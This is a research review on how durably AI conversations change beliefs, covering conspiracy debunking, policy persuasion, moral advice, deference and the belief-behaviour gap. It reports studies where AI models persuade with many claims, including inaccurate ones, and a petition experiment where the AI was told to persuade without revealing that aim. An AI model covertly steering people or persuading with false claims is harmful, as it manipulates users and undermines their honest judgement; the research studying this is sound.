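The best-known claim that AI can change minds durably concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, with an AI that argued against it. Confidence in the theory fell by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale in one experiment and 12.3 in another. Two months later, the researchers found no significant decay in the effect. This result stands out next to the advertising studies, although the effect may have declined by too little for the study to detect.

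In the experiment by Rabb and colleagues on antisemitic conspiracy theories, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with a control conversation about working from home. It lowered belief by 9.3 points more than a brief statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, so disapproval alone doesn't account for most of the change. Five to six weeks later, 896 of the 1,224 participants answered again, and the researchers report that 49 per cent of the effect remained.

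Looking only at the people who heard the counter-arguments gives a much higher figure. Their average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 right after it, then rose to 70.3 at the follow-up, so 12 points of the 14.9-point drop remained, or 80 per cent. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 80 and 49 per cent to the control group, who heard no counter-arguments but whose belief also fell during the wait. Regression to the mean would cause such a fall, because only people who rated a conspiracy theory as more likely true than false could take part. If the effect at the follow-up was about half of 13.1 points, the control group's belief must have fallen by between 5 and 6 points.

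The 49 per cent figure measures how well each person's change in belief on the first day predicted their change at the follow-up, on a scale where 1 would mean no decay and 0 complete decay. The share retained is usually calculated differently, by dividing the later difference between the groups by the earlier one. The researchers' method uses the data more efficiently but introduces two errors. Random variation in people's first-day answers weakens the prediction, which makes the effect look less durable than it is, while people who remember and repeat their first-day answers strengthen the prediction and make the effect look more durable. "About half" is therefore a rough figure, but some of the change was real and lasting, because a direct comparison of the groups at the follow-up still found a significant effect on belief.

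### One month after a political conversation

The evidence is clearer for conversations about policy, because the samples are larger and the researchers compared the groups directly. In the winter of 2024–25, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had people in the UK discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). Other participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. A month later, the researchers again asked for the opinions of participants who had talked with GPT-4o or read its message. The effects in this table are in percentage points compared with a control group, and each row follows the same people over time.

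| | Right after | One month later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Written message from GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

All three later effects are clearly above zero. The effects of the two conversations have 95 per cent intervals of about 2.1 to 4.2 points and 2.9 to 4.6 points, which makes them much more precise than any result on moral questions. A conversation of about nine minutes with an AI can change someone's opinion on a policy for at least a month.

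The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the first conversation's lead over the written message shrank from 2.75 points on the first day to 0.17 points after a month, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.019). One possible reason is that people feel some social pressure to give ground to a partner who has just answered their objections, and that pressure ends with the conversation. A long exchange may also contain more points than anyone can remember, so that a month later participants have kept about as much as someone who read one page. The message's effect after a month has a wide interval, from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so the conversation may still lead by a point or more.

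Ranking methods of moral persuasion by their immediate effects can be misleading, because a chatbot that greatly changes people's ratings in an afternoon may have no more lasting effect than a good leaflet.

### Ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. In three experiments, participants rated a stance on British policy and then discussed it by text with one of several recent AI models or a human persuader. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and many participants returned to discuss other issues.

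In September 2026 the researchers wrote to everyone again. In these three experiments 2,782 people answered, roughly two-thirds of those who had taken part.

| | Right after | At the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

After most of a year, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, while the effect of talking to a person no longer was. The researchers point out that participants who had only been telling them what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for that long. The 1.9 points are therefore better evidence than the 12.9 that people changed their minds.

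The AI's larger initial effect is enough to explain why a detectable amount of it remained. The AI started out 5.6 points ahead of the human persuaders, mainly because it made more factual claims in each conversation, and was still 1.5 points ahead at the follow-up (0.5 to 2.4). If the human persuaders' effect had faded at the same rate as the AI's, about 1 point of it would have remained, which is well inside the interval for the human effect. These results therefore don't show that opinions last longer when they come from an AI.

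Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the human one, though they had reason to expect it would. Long, rapid AI messages leave people less time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny fade sooner.

Three features of the follow-up make the 14 per cent figure less reliable. The interval for the AI's effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which is about 3 to 26 per cent of the original 12.9, even if the 12.9 is exact. The follow-up also came about ten months after two of the experiments but only five months after the third, so the share left after a full ten months may be slightly lower. Finally, the researchers did not register their plan for the follow-up in advance, although they had done so for the original experiments. They did check whether the loss of participants could explain the AI's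 lead over human persuaders, and found that the lead remained.

### Fitting a curve to the two follow-ups

A result at one month and another at ten make it possible to try out the decay formulas from the hypothetical meat trial. Take 40 per cent as a round figure for the share retained after one month. If the effect fades exponentially, its half-life h satisfies

2^(−1/h) = 0.40

which gives h = 0.76 months, or about 23 days. After ten months the share left would be 0.40 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.01 per cent. Of an initial effect of 12.9 points, roughly a thousandth of a point would remain. The observed 1.9 points is far larger, and even the bottom of its interval, 0.4 points, is hundreds of times what this curve predicts.

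An exponential curve fitted to the later result, with 14 per cent of the effect left after ten months, also fails to match the one-month result. Its half-life is about three and a half months, so 82 per cent of the effect should remain after one month, but the actual figure was about half that. No single half-life fits both follow-ups, so the rate of fading must slow over time.

The formula with a lasting part can fit them. Ten months is long enough for the fading part to have practically vanished, so the lasting share p must be about 0.14. The one-month result then fixes the half-life of the rest:

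0.14 + 0.86 · 2^(−1/h) = 0.40

The half-life is h = 0.58 months, or just under 18 days. Under this model, if a conversation moves people by 13 points, about 11 of those points fade at that rate and nearly 2 last.

But a lasting part is not the only way to fit the two results. A power curve, like those that Hill and colleagues tried on advertising, also passes through both:

E(t) = E0 · (1 + t/0.18)^(−0.49)

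Here, t is the time in months. This curve keeps falling, but more and more slowly. The table compares the share of the effect that would remain under each formula.

| Time since the conversation | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fades, half-life 23 days | 81% | 40% | 6% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 14% lasts, the rest has a half-life of 18 days | 79% | 40% | 16% | 14% | 14% |
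| Power curve | 67% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 9% |

The follow-ups rule out the top row but don't distinguish between the other two, only one of which includes a permanent change. More data of the same quality would not quickly tell them apart. For an initial effect of 13 points, the two curves are about 1.1 points apart at three months and 0.6 points apart at two years, while the standard error of the ten-month estimate was about 0.7 points.

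Both curves are tentative because they combine results from different models given different instructions. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o, which used a variety of strategies and moved opinion by about 9 points. The ten-month figure comes mostly from newer models, which the researchers had told to concentrate on information and which moved opinion by about 13 points. If the effect of information lasts longer than that of, say, storytelling, the newer models' effect may have been well above 40 per cent of its original size after a month, and the fading part would then have a half-life longer than 18 days. The share of the effect that lasts is also uncertain. The half-life of the rest would be 22 days if that share is 3 per cent, and 13 days if it is 26 per cent.

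The opinion pieces are another reason for caution. Coppock and colleagues found that about half of the articles' effect remained after both ten and thirty days, whereas the curve with an 18-day half-life would have left 72 per cent after ten days and 40 per cent after thirty. Most of the month's decline must therefore have happened in the first ten days. The effect of AI conversations may fade the same way, but nobody in these two political studies measured it between the first day and the end of the first month.

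Sheen's first experiment on kidney sales included an early follow-up, and about 62 per cent of the effect remained after one week, 33 per cent after seven weeks and 31 per cent after eighteen. The power curve gives 67, 33 and 21 per cent at those times, and the curve with a lasting part gives 79, 26 and 15. It is encouraging that a question about what the law should allow people to do with their bodies produced results similar to those from British policy debates. But the effects at seven and eighteen weeks were not distinguishable from zero, so they are compatible with either curve and with complete fading.

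### Facts, policies and moral beliefs

If Crabtree and colleagues are right that factual corrections last longer than reductions in prejudice, the corrections should also last longer than changes of opinion on policy. Someone's opinion on a flat tax, for example, depends on how they weigh fairness, simplicity, the needs of public services and their view of the politicians who want it. A conversation can make the case for simplicity vivid without refuting the case for fairness.

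The evidence that factual corrections last longer is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Costello's result at two months supports it strongly, but the other results, after about a month, hardly differ. The share of the initial effect that remained was 49 per cent for antisemitic conspiracy theories, about 50 per cent for opinion pieces and for GPT-4o's written message, and 36 to 42 per cent for GPT-4o's conversations. The 49 per cent figure was also calculated differently from the others. If factual corrections generally lasted much longer, these results should show it.

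A comparison within one experiment is more useful, because the same people had the same conversation. Rabb and colleagues asked participants both whether they believed the conspiracy theory and how favourably they saw Jews. On average, the conversation did not change how participants felt about Jews. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. At the follow-up, a direct comparison between the groups still showed an effect on conspiracy beliefs but no longer a significant one on this group's feelings. This could mean that changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in attitudes, but the effect on feelings was also smaller and measured in fewer people, which would make it harder to detect. When the researchers used their other method, the two effects appeared to have faded about equally, with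 53 per cent of the change in feelings still evident.

Moral beliefs usually combine a value judgment with a factual premise, such as that pigs on factory farms suffer or that people can stay healthy without meat. If an AI corrects a mistake about the premise, the correction might last as long as the effect of debunking a conspiracy theory. But the premise does not settle what is right. Someone can remember for years that she doesn't need meat and still drift back to thinking that her enjoyment justifies eating it. That judgment depends on how much weight she gives an animal's suffering against a person's pleasure, and no later discovery will stop her from changing that weight back. In this respect, a moral belief is more like a policy opinion.

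Arguments from parallel cases may be an exception. Noticing an inconsistency in one's own views, as in May's example of pets and farm animals, resembles learning a fact, and the parallel may be hard to forget even for someone who never finds a satisfying answer to it. If so, the effects of these arguments should last longer than those of appeals to sympathy or to a general principle. Researchers could test this by asking about the premise, the parallel and the verdict separately at each follow-up. If people still accepted the premise but their verdict had returned to its old level, researchers could see where the change had been lost.

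Until someone does this, the policy results are the best available guide to how the effect of a single conversation about a moral question fades. They suggest that a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4 points after a month and to between 1 and 2 points after ten months (range about 0.3 to 2.6). Strong moral feelings could make it fade faster. Only 43 per cent of the gain in support for transgender rights remained after one week, compared with at least two-thirds under both curves, although the 43 per cent estimate was very uncertain. On a question that people seldom discuss, such as payment for kidneys, the change might fade somewhat more slowly than the policy figures imply.

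## Whether people weigh the AI's reasons or defer to it

Two people can change their answers by the same amount, one after thinking through the chatbot's reasons and the other because they trusted it. If the cause of a change affects how long it lasts, researchers could estimate on the first day which changes are likely to last.

### Two routes to a new opinion

The elaboration likelihood model is the best-known theory linking why a belief changed to how long the change lasts. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) explain in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that it grew out of their attempts to understand why some persuasion lasts longer. They define elaboration as careful thought about relevant information. People want to hold correct opinions but can't examine every message, so how much they elaborate depends on whether they care about the question and are able to think it through.

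People judge arguments on their merits when they are both motivated and able to do so, which the model calls the central route. Otherwise they tend to rely on a peripheral cue, such as the speaker's expertise, that makes a conclusion seem acceptable even if they haven't examined the arguments. Most persuasion falls between these extremes.

Suppose a woman has promised to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200 and then finds she could get $300 online. A chatbot advises her to keep her promise. She takes the central route if she thinks about what her uncle is counting on and how she would feel in his place, and the peripheral route if she adopts the advice because it sounds sensible.

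Petty and Cacioppo predict that her opinion will last longer, hold up better against counter-arguments and influence what she does more if she weighs the arguments. To judge each argument, she has to compare it with what she already knows, which strengthens the links between the opinion and her other beliefs. The opinion and the reasons for it then come to mind more easily when someone asks about the laptop again or tells her she is being foolish. She may also be more confident in the opinion because she remembers having thought hard about it.

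The prediction applies to people whose beliefs have changed by the same amount. A large change produced by a cue could still be larger after a month than a small change produced by reasoning, and a cue can also have a lasting effect if people encounter it often enough. Careful thought can also be biased. Someone who badly wants the extra $100 may think hard about the laptop but consider only the reasons for breaking her promise.

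### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The laptop dilemma comes from Landes and colleagues, who ran three experiments to test whether people follow an AI's moral advice because of the reasons it gives. In the first, 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas and read four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Some participants always read advice to put others first, and some always read advice to put themselves first.

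On a 100-point scale, people who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read the altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the researchers found no difference in how much each influenced their answers. This is weak evidence that the two were equally influential, because the sample was so small that the true difference in their influence could be nearly as large as the influence itself.

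The second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether an AI's record matters. Participants first asked an LLM called AdviceAI for help with problems they chose. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless answers. For example, it told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible advice on either the laptop or a used car, which participants had already judged once.

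A bad record did not make this advice less persuasive. The gap between the effects of selfish and altruistic advice was about 24 points when AdviceAI had been helpful and 29 when it had been useless. That difference could be due to chance, but the bad record is unlikely to have reduced the AI's influence by more than about 5 points. Participants had noticed the useless version's nonsense, rating its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version.

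In the third experiment, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, but the text supporting the recommendation varied by group. One group read the original advice. Another read a recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

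| Reasons for the selfish option | People | Average movement towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | 220 | About 10 points |
| None | 223 | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | 220 | −7 points |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. The paper gives only a combined average for these two groups, and the 10-point figure is based on it. People given absurd reasons moved away from the option AdviceAI had recommended, which the researchers had not predicted.

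Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025) found a similar result with a much more serious dilemma, the bridge case from their earlier experiment. They showed 1,269 people advice on whether to push the stranger in front of the trolley. For some participants, they removed the argument and left only the recommendation. The table gives the share who then said pushing the stranger was right.

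| Adviser and advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no detectable difference for either adviser. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), suggests that people may take advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, it matters little who gives the advice, but a chatbot can give it at any hour.

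### What this does and does not show about deference

These results don't fit well with the idea that the AI's arguments were mainly what persuaded people. They don't fit ordinary deference either, since people normally stop deferring to an expert who turns out to be incompetent. Landes and colleagues propose that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and treat it as good enough to follow if they find none. This would explain why nonsense about sentient laptops made AdviceAI less persuasive, but nonsense about potted plants in its answer to an earlier question did not.

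Although the experiment shows that AdviceAI didn't have to state its reasons, participants who seemed to defer may have been weighing reasons they supplied themselves. A bare recommendation can prompt people to think, and most adults can work out why someone might prefer $300 to $200. The neutral summary even mentioned both prices.

The comparison is also less precise than the phrase "no more persuasive" suggests. Good reasons moved people about 3 points further than no reasons, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −1 to 7. At the top of that range, the reasons would have added as much as the recommendation did alone. The experiment had no group that judged the dilemma twice without advice. If people tend to give a more generous answer the second time, the absurd reasons may have had no effect, and the bare recommendation may have had a larger effect than it seems.

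Asking participants why they changed their minds doesn't settle whether they weighed the AI's reasons or deferred to it. People who had read good reasons said they had rethought their answer more than people who had read none, but their answers didn't shift detectably more. In the bridge experiment, those who followed the advice found the same advice more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT than when they thought it came from a moral adviser. They also considered ChatGPT the lesser moral authority. Krügel and colleagues think people may justify their choice afterwards by citing whatever strength the adviser seems to have.

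In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan to judge two trolley dilemmas, then showed them a video of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite view. Afterwards, 32 per cent changed their answer to the switch dilemma and 37 per cent changed their answer to the bridge dilemma. Neither trust in AI nor experience with LLMs predicted who would change their answer. People were more likely to change their answer to a dilemma they had found difficult. In the switch dilemma, people who had been less confident of their answer were also more likely to change it.

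This fits the suggestion that people welcome a way out of a hard choice. Among the older participants, those who switched on the bridge dilemma also scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. The elaboration likelihood model would predict this if they found it harder to examine the argument. But unsure people probably start near the middle of the scale, where a small movement counts as switching sides. Some would also have switched without hearing from ChatGPT. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated similar dilemmas after a week, one in seven answers switched sides.

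Researchers could better test for deference by giving participants a new case to which the AI's reason applies but its recommendation does not. They could also later tell some participants that the reason was mistaken, and others that the AI had picked its recommendation at random. People who had weighed the reason should respond mainly to the first correction, and people who had deferred should respond mainly to the second.

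Landes and colleagues expect the changes they observed to be fairly short-lived, because people seem to have responded to superficial features of the advice. They did not contact participants again, so good reasons and bare recommendations may have similar effects on the first day but very different ones a month later.

### When more claims persuade more

Content played a much larger role in experiments on government policy. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in conversations about British policy and compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of human or AI persuader. The average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups (R² = 0.89). That figure doesn't apply to why one person changes her mind and another doesn't, because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences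 between individuals.

The researchers also tested whether the AI's speed gave it an advantage. Champion debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. At full speed, the AI had moved opinions 4.1 percentage points further than debaters who had practised against it, but at human speed it had no detectable lead (interval −1.7 to 1.6 points).

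Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much it had taught them, fell by about 12 points out of 100 when it slowed down. Their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell by only about half as much. This suggests that the full-speed AI persuaded people by telling them more.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. After practicing, the debaters made only about five claims per conversation but were just as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the time people spent waiting, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

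It is also unclear whether people weighed the claims or were just impressed by them. Accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well than all claims together (R² = 0.75), and within conversations, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants whose AI partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the number of claims matters: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

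The number of arguments can act as a peripheral cue. Petty and Cacioppo discuss a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to prefer a brand. An older smoker who worries about her health may think about the reasons, while a teenager who doesn't smoke may notice only that there are a lot of them. The same list can therefore persuade through its content or its length, and researchers can't tell which one persuaded a reader by counting the claims.

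Reasons probably persuade more than a bare recommendation when people could not have thought of them on their own, which would reconcile the policy results with the moral ones. Few people need an AI to tell them that a promise matters or that money is useful, so stating these reasons adds little to a recommendation. On a question such as immigration or taxation, an AI can supply facts that people didn't know. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, a conversation full of evidence also worked much better than a short statement that the belief was false and dangerous.

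Even then, people may be deferring on the facts. Someone who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check them all, so she has to take most on trust, though she may still decide for herself what follows from them. In a moral conversation, a person might likewise accept an AI's account of conditions on pig farms without question, then think hard about whether those conditions make it wrong to buy bacon.

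### Memory, and a puzzle about speed

Sheen chose conversations for the experiments on kidney sales because replying to a chatbot should make people think. They have to put their own view into words and answer an objection, which takes more effort than reading. If effort makes opinions last, opinions changed by conversation should last longer than those changed by a written message.

Sheen's second experiment, in which the chatbot discussed either kidney sales or free trade, tested one part of this idea. A week after talking with the chatbot, 454 people rated how vividly they remembered the conversation and wrote down one of the chatbot's arguments, which the research team checked for accuracy. People with more vivid memories had moved slightly further towards the chatbot's position since before the conversation (r = 0.12), but those with more accurate memories had not (r = −0.01).

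With a correlation of 0.12, vividness accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how much people changed. People who changed their minds may remember the occasion better because they did so, so the correlation doesn't show that vivid memories make an opinion last. By then, the persuaded group as a whole no longer differed significantly from the control group.

The result for accuracy could mean that people kept the conclusion without the reasons, as someone who defers would, or that they weighed the reasons and later forgot them. The second is possible under the elaboration likelihood model, in which people's thoughts in response to an argument matter more than their recall of it. Someone might forget what the chatbot said about waiting lists for transplants but remember deciding that she would sell a kidney to save her house. To test the model, researchers would need to ask people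 what they had thought during the conversation as well as what the chatbot had told them.

Other results fit the model less well. When GPT-4o discussed British politics, the effect of its conversations shrank by a larger share over a month than the effect of its written message, although talking should take more thought than reading. In the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effects didn't noticeably fade faster than those of human persuaders, even though its rapid messages should have left less time for thought.

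People may have had more time to think than the AI's speed suggests. The AI wrote its replies in under a second, but participants could take up to four minutes to answer each one. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Six replies of 294 words each take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary pace, which leaves about seven minutes for thinking and typing. People waiting for a human debater's next message also have time to think, but they may spend it looking at something else.

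The AI's effects may also have faded faster than the human persuaders', even though the follow-up didn't show it. The best estimate is that a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months, but the share of the human persuaders' effect that remained could be anywhere from none to about a quarter. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence against the elaboration likelihood model. It does count against a confident prediction that opinions people get from a fast, talkative machine will soon disappear.

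### Whether people should defer on moral questions

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference even when the adviser is right. Landes and colleagues summarise several of their objections. Alison Hills argues that deference gets in the way of moral understanding. Someone who promised her uncle a laptop, and gives it to him only because a chatbot told her to, doesn't know why the promise was binding, so she can't tell whether she would still owe him the laptop if he had only said he might want it. Robert Howell argues that deference also falls short of virtue, since a good person's actions should come from her own character. Others object that deference is inauthentic, or that people who defer contribute less to their community's moral thinking.

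One argument for deference is that mistakes often hurt someone other than the person deciding. If an adviser is more likely to be right, ignoring its advice puts those people at greater risk. A doctor who is unsure whether to continue a dying patient's treatment shouldn't use the case to develop her own moral understanding if a wiser colleague is available. She can still work out the reasons afterwards. The argument is strongest when the stakes are high and there is little time.

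Much then depends on whether people can identify a reliable moral adviser. A physicist's predictions can fail in ways that outsiders can see, but people usually judge moral advice by their own moral views, which are what is in doubt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a further difficulty with LLMs. When four of them judged the same conflicts told in different ways, superficial changes in wording made relatively little difference, but changing the narrator's point of view often changed the verdict. If two sisters each asked a chatbot about the same quarrel, it could therefore tell both of them that they were right.

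Supporters of artificial moral advisers, AI systems designed to improve people's moral decisions, disagree about how much such a system should do. Some want it to point out users' biases, some want it to question users as Socrates did, and a few would let it make the decisions. Critics fear that people who rely on these systems will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Krügel and colleagues add that chatbots give their developers considerable power over users' moral judgements.

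In a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), which Landes and colleagues cite, people rated an LLM's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. Supporters can point to this as evidence that people already think well of AI advice. The ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, though, and readers may prefer advice that is fluent or that agrees with them.

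People's ratings of advice are also a poor guide to how much it influences them. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39. In the second, the selfish advice changed answers by an average of 22 points, compared with 15 for the altruistic advice. People's first answers leaned towards altruism, however, so they had more room to move towards selfishness.

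An adviser that asks questions instead of making recommendations would avoid the most obvious kind of deference. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, the opinions people form with its help should also last longer, though they might not be better. In the choice-blindness experiments, people talked themselves into opinions they had never held, and a chatbot could lead people to do the same by choosing which questions to ask.

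## Whether behaviour changes along with belief

Someone can come to believe that eating meat is wrong, by weighing the reasons or by trusting a chatbot, and still keep eating it. Psychologists have studied such gaps between belief and behaviour for about ninety years, mostly by asking people what they think of an action and then checking whether they take it. Few of these studies concern morality, but they give an idea of how much people's behaviour usually changes when they change their minds.

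### The general size of the gap

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together the main reviews of how well attitudes and intentions predict behaviour. An attitude here is a person's overall evaluation of doing something, such as giving blood, and an intention is a decision to do it. In 426 studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later, the average correlation was 0.30. For intentions it was 0.42, across 465 studies. Attitudes therefore account for about 9 per cent of the variation in what people do, and intentions for about 18 per cent. Some of this reflects past behaviour, since people who approve of giving blood have often given it before. When researchers controlled for past behaviour, the correlations fell to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

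Experiments are better evidence of what happens when a mind changes. Conner and Norman describe a review of 87 interventions that had changed people's attitudes by an average of *d* = 0.47, and in which behaviour later changed by 0.38. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had changed intentions by an average of 0.66, and found that behaviour changed by 0.36.

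These figures make the gap look fairly small, but the interventions may have changed behaviour in other ways, for instance by making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that had hardly changed intentions (*d* = 0.07). Behaviour still changed by 0.20, more than half as much as in the other 47.

The effects were smaller when researchers waited more than about eleven weeks to measure behaviour, and when the behaviour was likely to be a habit. Changing attitudes also had less effect on things people do often, such as choosing food, than on things they do rarely, such as going for cancer screening. It was harder to get people to do less of something than to do more of it. Eating less meat is therefore a harder case than signing a petition, because it means doing less of something people do often.

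*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) combined results from 4,598 people who had formed opinions about things that were new to them, since past experience with familiar things could have produced both the opinion and the behaviour. Opinions predicted behaviour best when they came to mind easily and stayed the same over time. They came to mind more easily if people had direct experience of the thing or had stated their opinion often, and were more stable if people felt confident and had heard only one side.

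A conversation with a persuasive chatbot meets some of these conditions, since it presents mainly one side and gets people to state their views. But it provides no direct experience, and people usually hear the other side later at home or at work. Persuaded opinions also fade over months, and a belief that someone no longer holds can't guide her behaviour.

Moral beliefs might guide behaviour better than most attitudes. According to Conner and Norman, people act more consistently on attitudes that they regard as matters of right and wrong. In a study of precautions against Covid-19, however, seeing the matter as one of right and wrong no longer made a detectable difference once the researchers allowed for other features of the attitude, such as its importance to the person. How pleasant people find an act also predicts their behaviour better (0.30) than how useful or healthy they think it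 is (0.19), and a moral argument against eating bacon doesn't change how pleasant it is to eat.

### Professors of ethics

If moral arguments improve behaviour, the improvement should be easiest to see in philosophers who specialise in ethics. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) summarises 18 comparisons between ethicists and other professors, most of which found no clear difference. Both groups voted about 1.1 times a year. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of emails that appeared to come from students, compared with 59 per cent for other philosophers and 58 per cent for professors in other subjects. When a philosophers' association had no way of enforcing its conference fee, 74 per cent of speakers and other participants in ethics sessions paid it, compared with 76 per cent in other sessions. Ethicists may be worse at returning library books. Among fairly obscure philosophy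 books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the rest.

Combining 17 of the measures gave about 18,000 observations. Ethicists broke the norm in question 20.8 per cent of the time and other philosophers 21.1 per cent (95 per cent interval for the difference, −1.5 to 0.8 points). These figures treat all breaches as equal, so leaving a coffee cup under a chair counts the same as ignoring a student, and most of the observations come from the email and conference studies. But weighting every measure equally also showed no difference.

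The most useful data on the gap between belief and behaviour come from a survey that asked 573 American professors what they thought was right and later asked them what they did.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said the typical professor had no need to give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
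| Said they had given at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) report that ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but only 8 points less likely to have eaten it the night before, a difference that could be due to chance. On a vaguer question about how many meals a week included meat, 27 per cent of ethicists answered none, about twice the share among professors outside philosophy. But these answers didn't fit the ones about the previous evening, and Rust and Schwitzgebel suspect that people fudged their answers.

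Rust and Schwitzgebel consider five explanations for the ethicists' ordinary behaviour. The first is that reasoning mostly justifies what intuition has already decided, a view Haidt cites their findings to support. Second, reasoning might change behaviour only on the narrow questions a philosopher works on. People at sessions on environmental ethics left less litter (3 per cent against 12), although only 67 of them were observed and tidy people may be drawn to the subject. Third, reflection may show people what they are allowed to do as often as what they ought to do. For example, a man on the sofa while his wife washes up knows that helping would be better, but he reasons about whether staying there is acceptable. Fourth, ethicists may start with weaker moral intuitions than other people and use arguments to compensate. Fifth, good reasoning may improve their behaviour about as often as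 clever excuses make it worse.

The authors decline to choose between these explanations. An earlier paper, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, suggests a way to test one of them. If ethicists used arguments mainly to excuse what they did anyway, their views should match their behaviour more closely than other people's do. But the correlation between views and behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The answers about meat look more like what the paper calls "motivationally ineffectual discovery", in which people work out what is right and carry on as before.

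Later surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and in China produced broadly similar results, although the German-speaking ethicists reported eating less meat. All these studies compare people who chose different careers, so they can't show what an argument does to a person's behaviour. The randomised class on meat ethics is better evidence on this question. Students who took it bought less meat for at least several weeks.

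### Signing a petition

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that asked people to sign real petitions. The experiments took place in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 people in the UK. Most of them talked by text with an AI, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, about one of ten petitions. Several petitions raised moral questions, such as how farms treat mother pigs and whether people seeking asylum should be allowed to work. The AI was instructed to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

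To sign a petition, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. After conversations of about seven minutes, the persuaded group was 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The experiments used different AI models, petitions and instructions, so it isn't clear why the second effect was larger.

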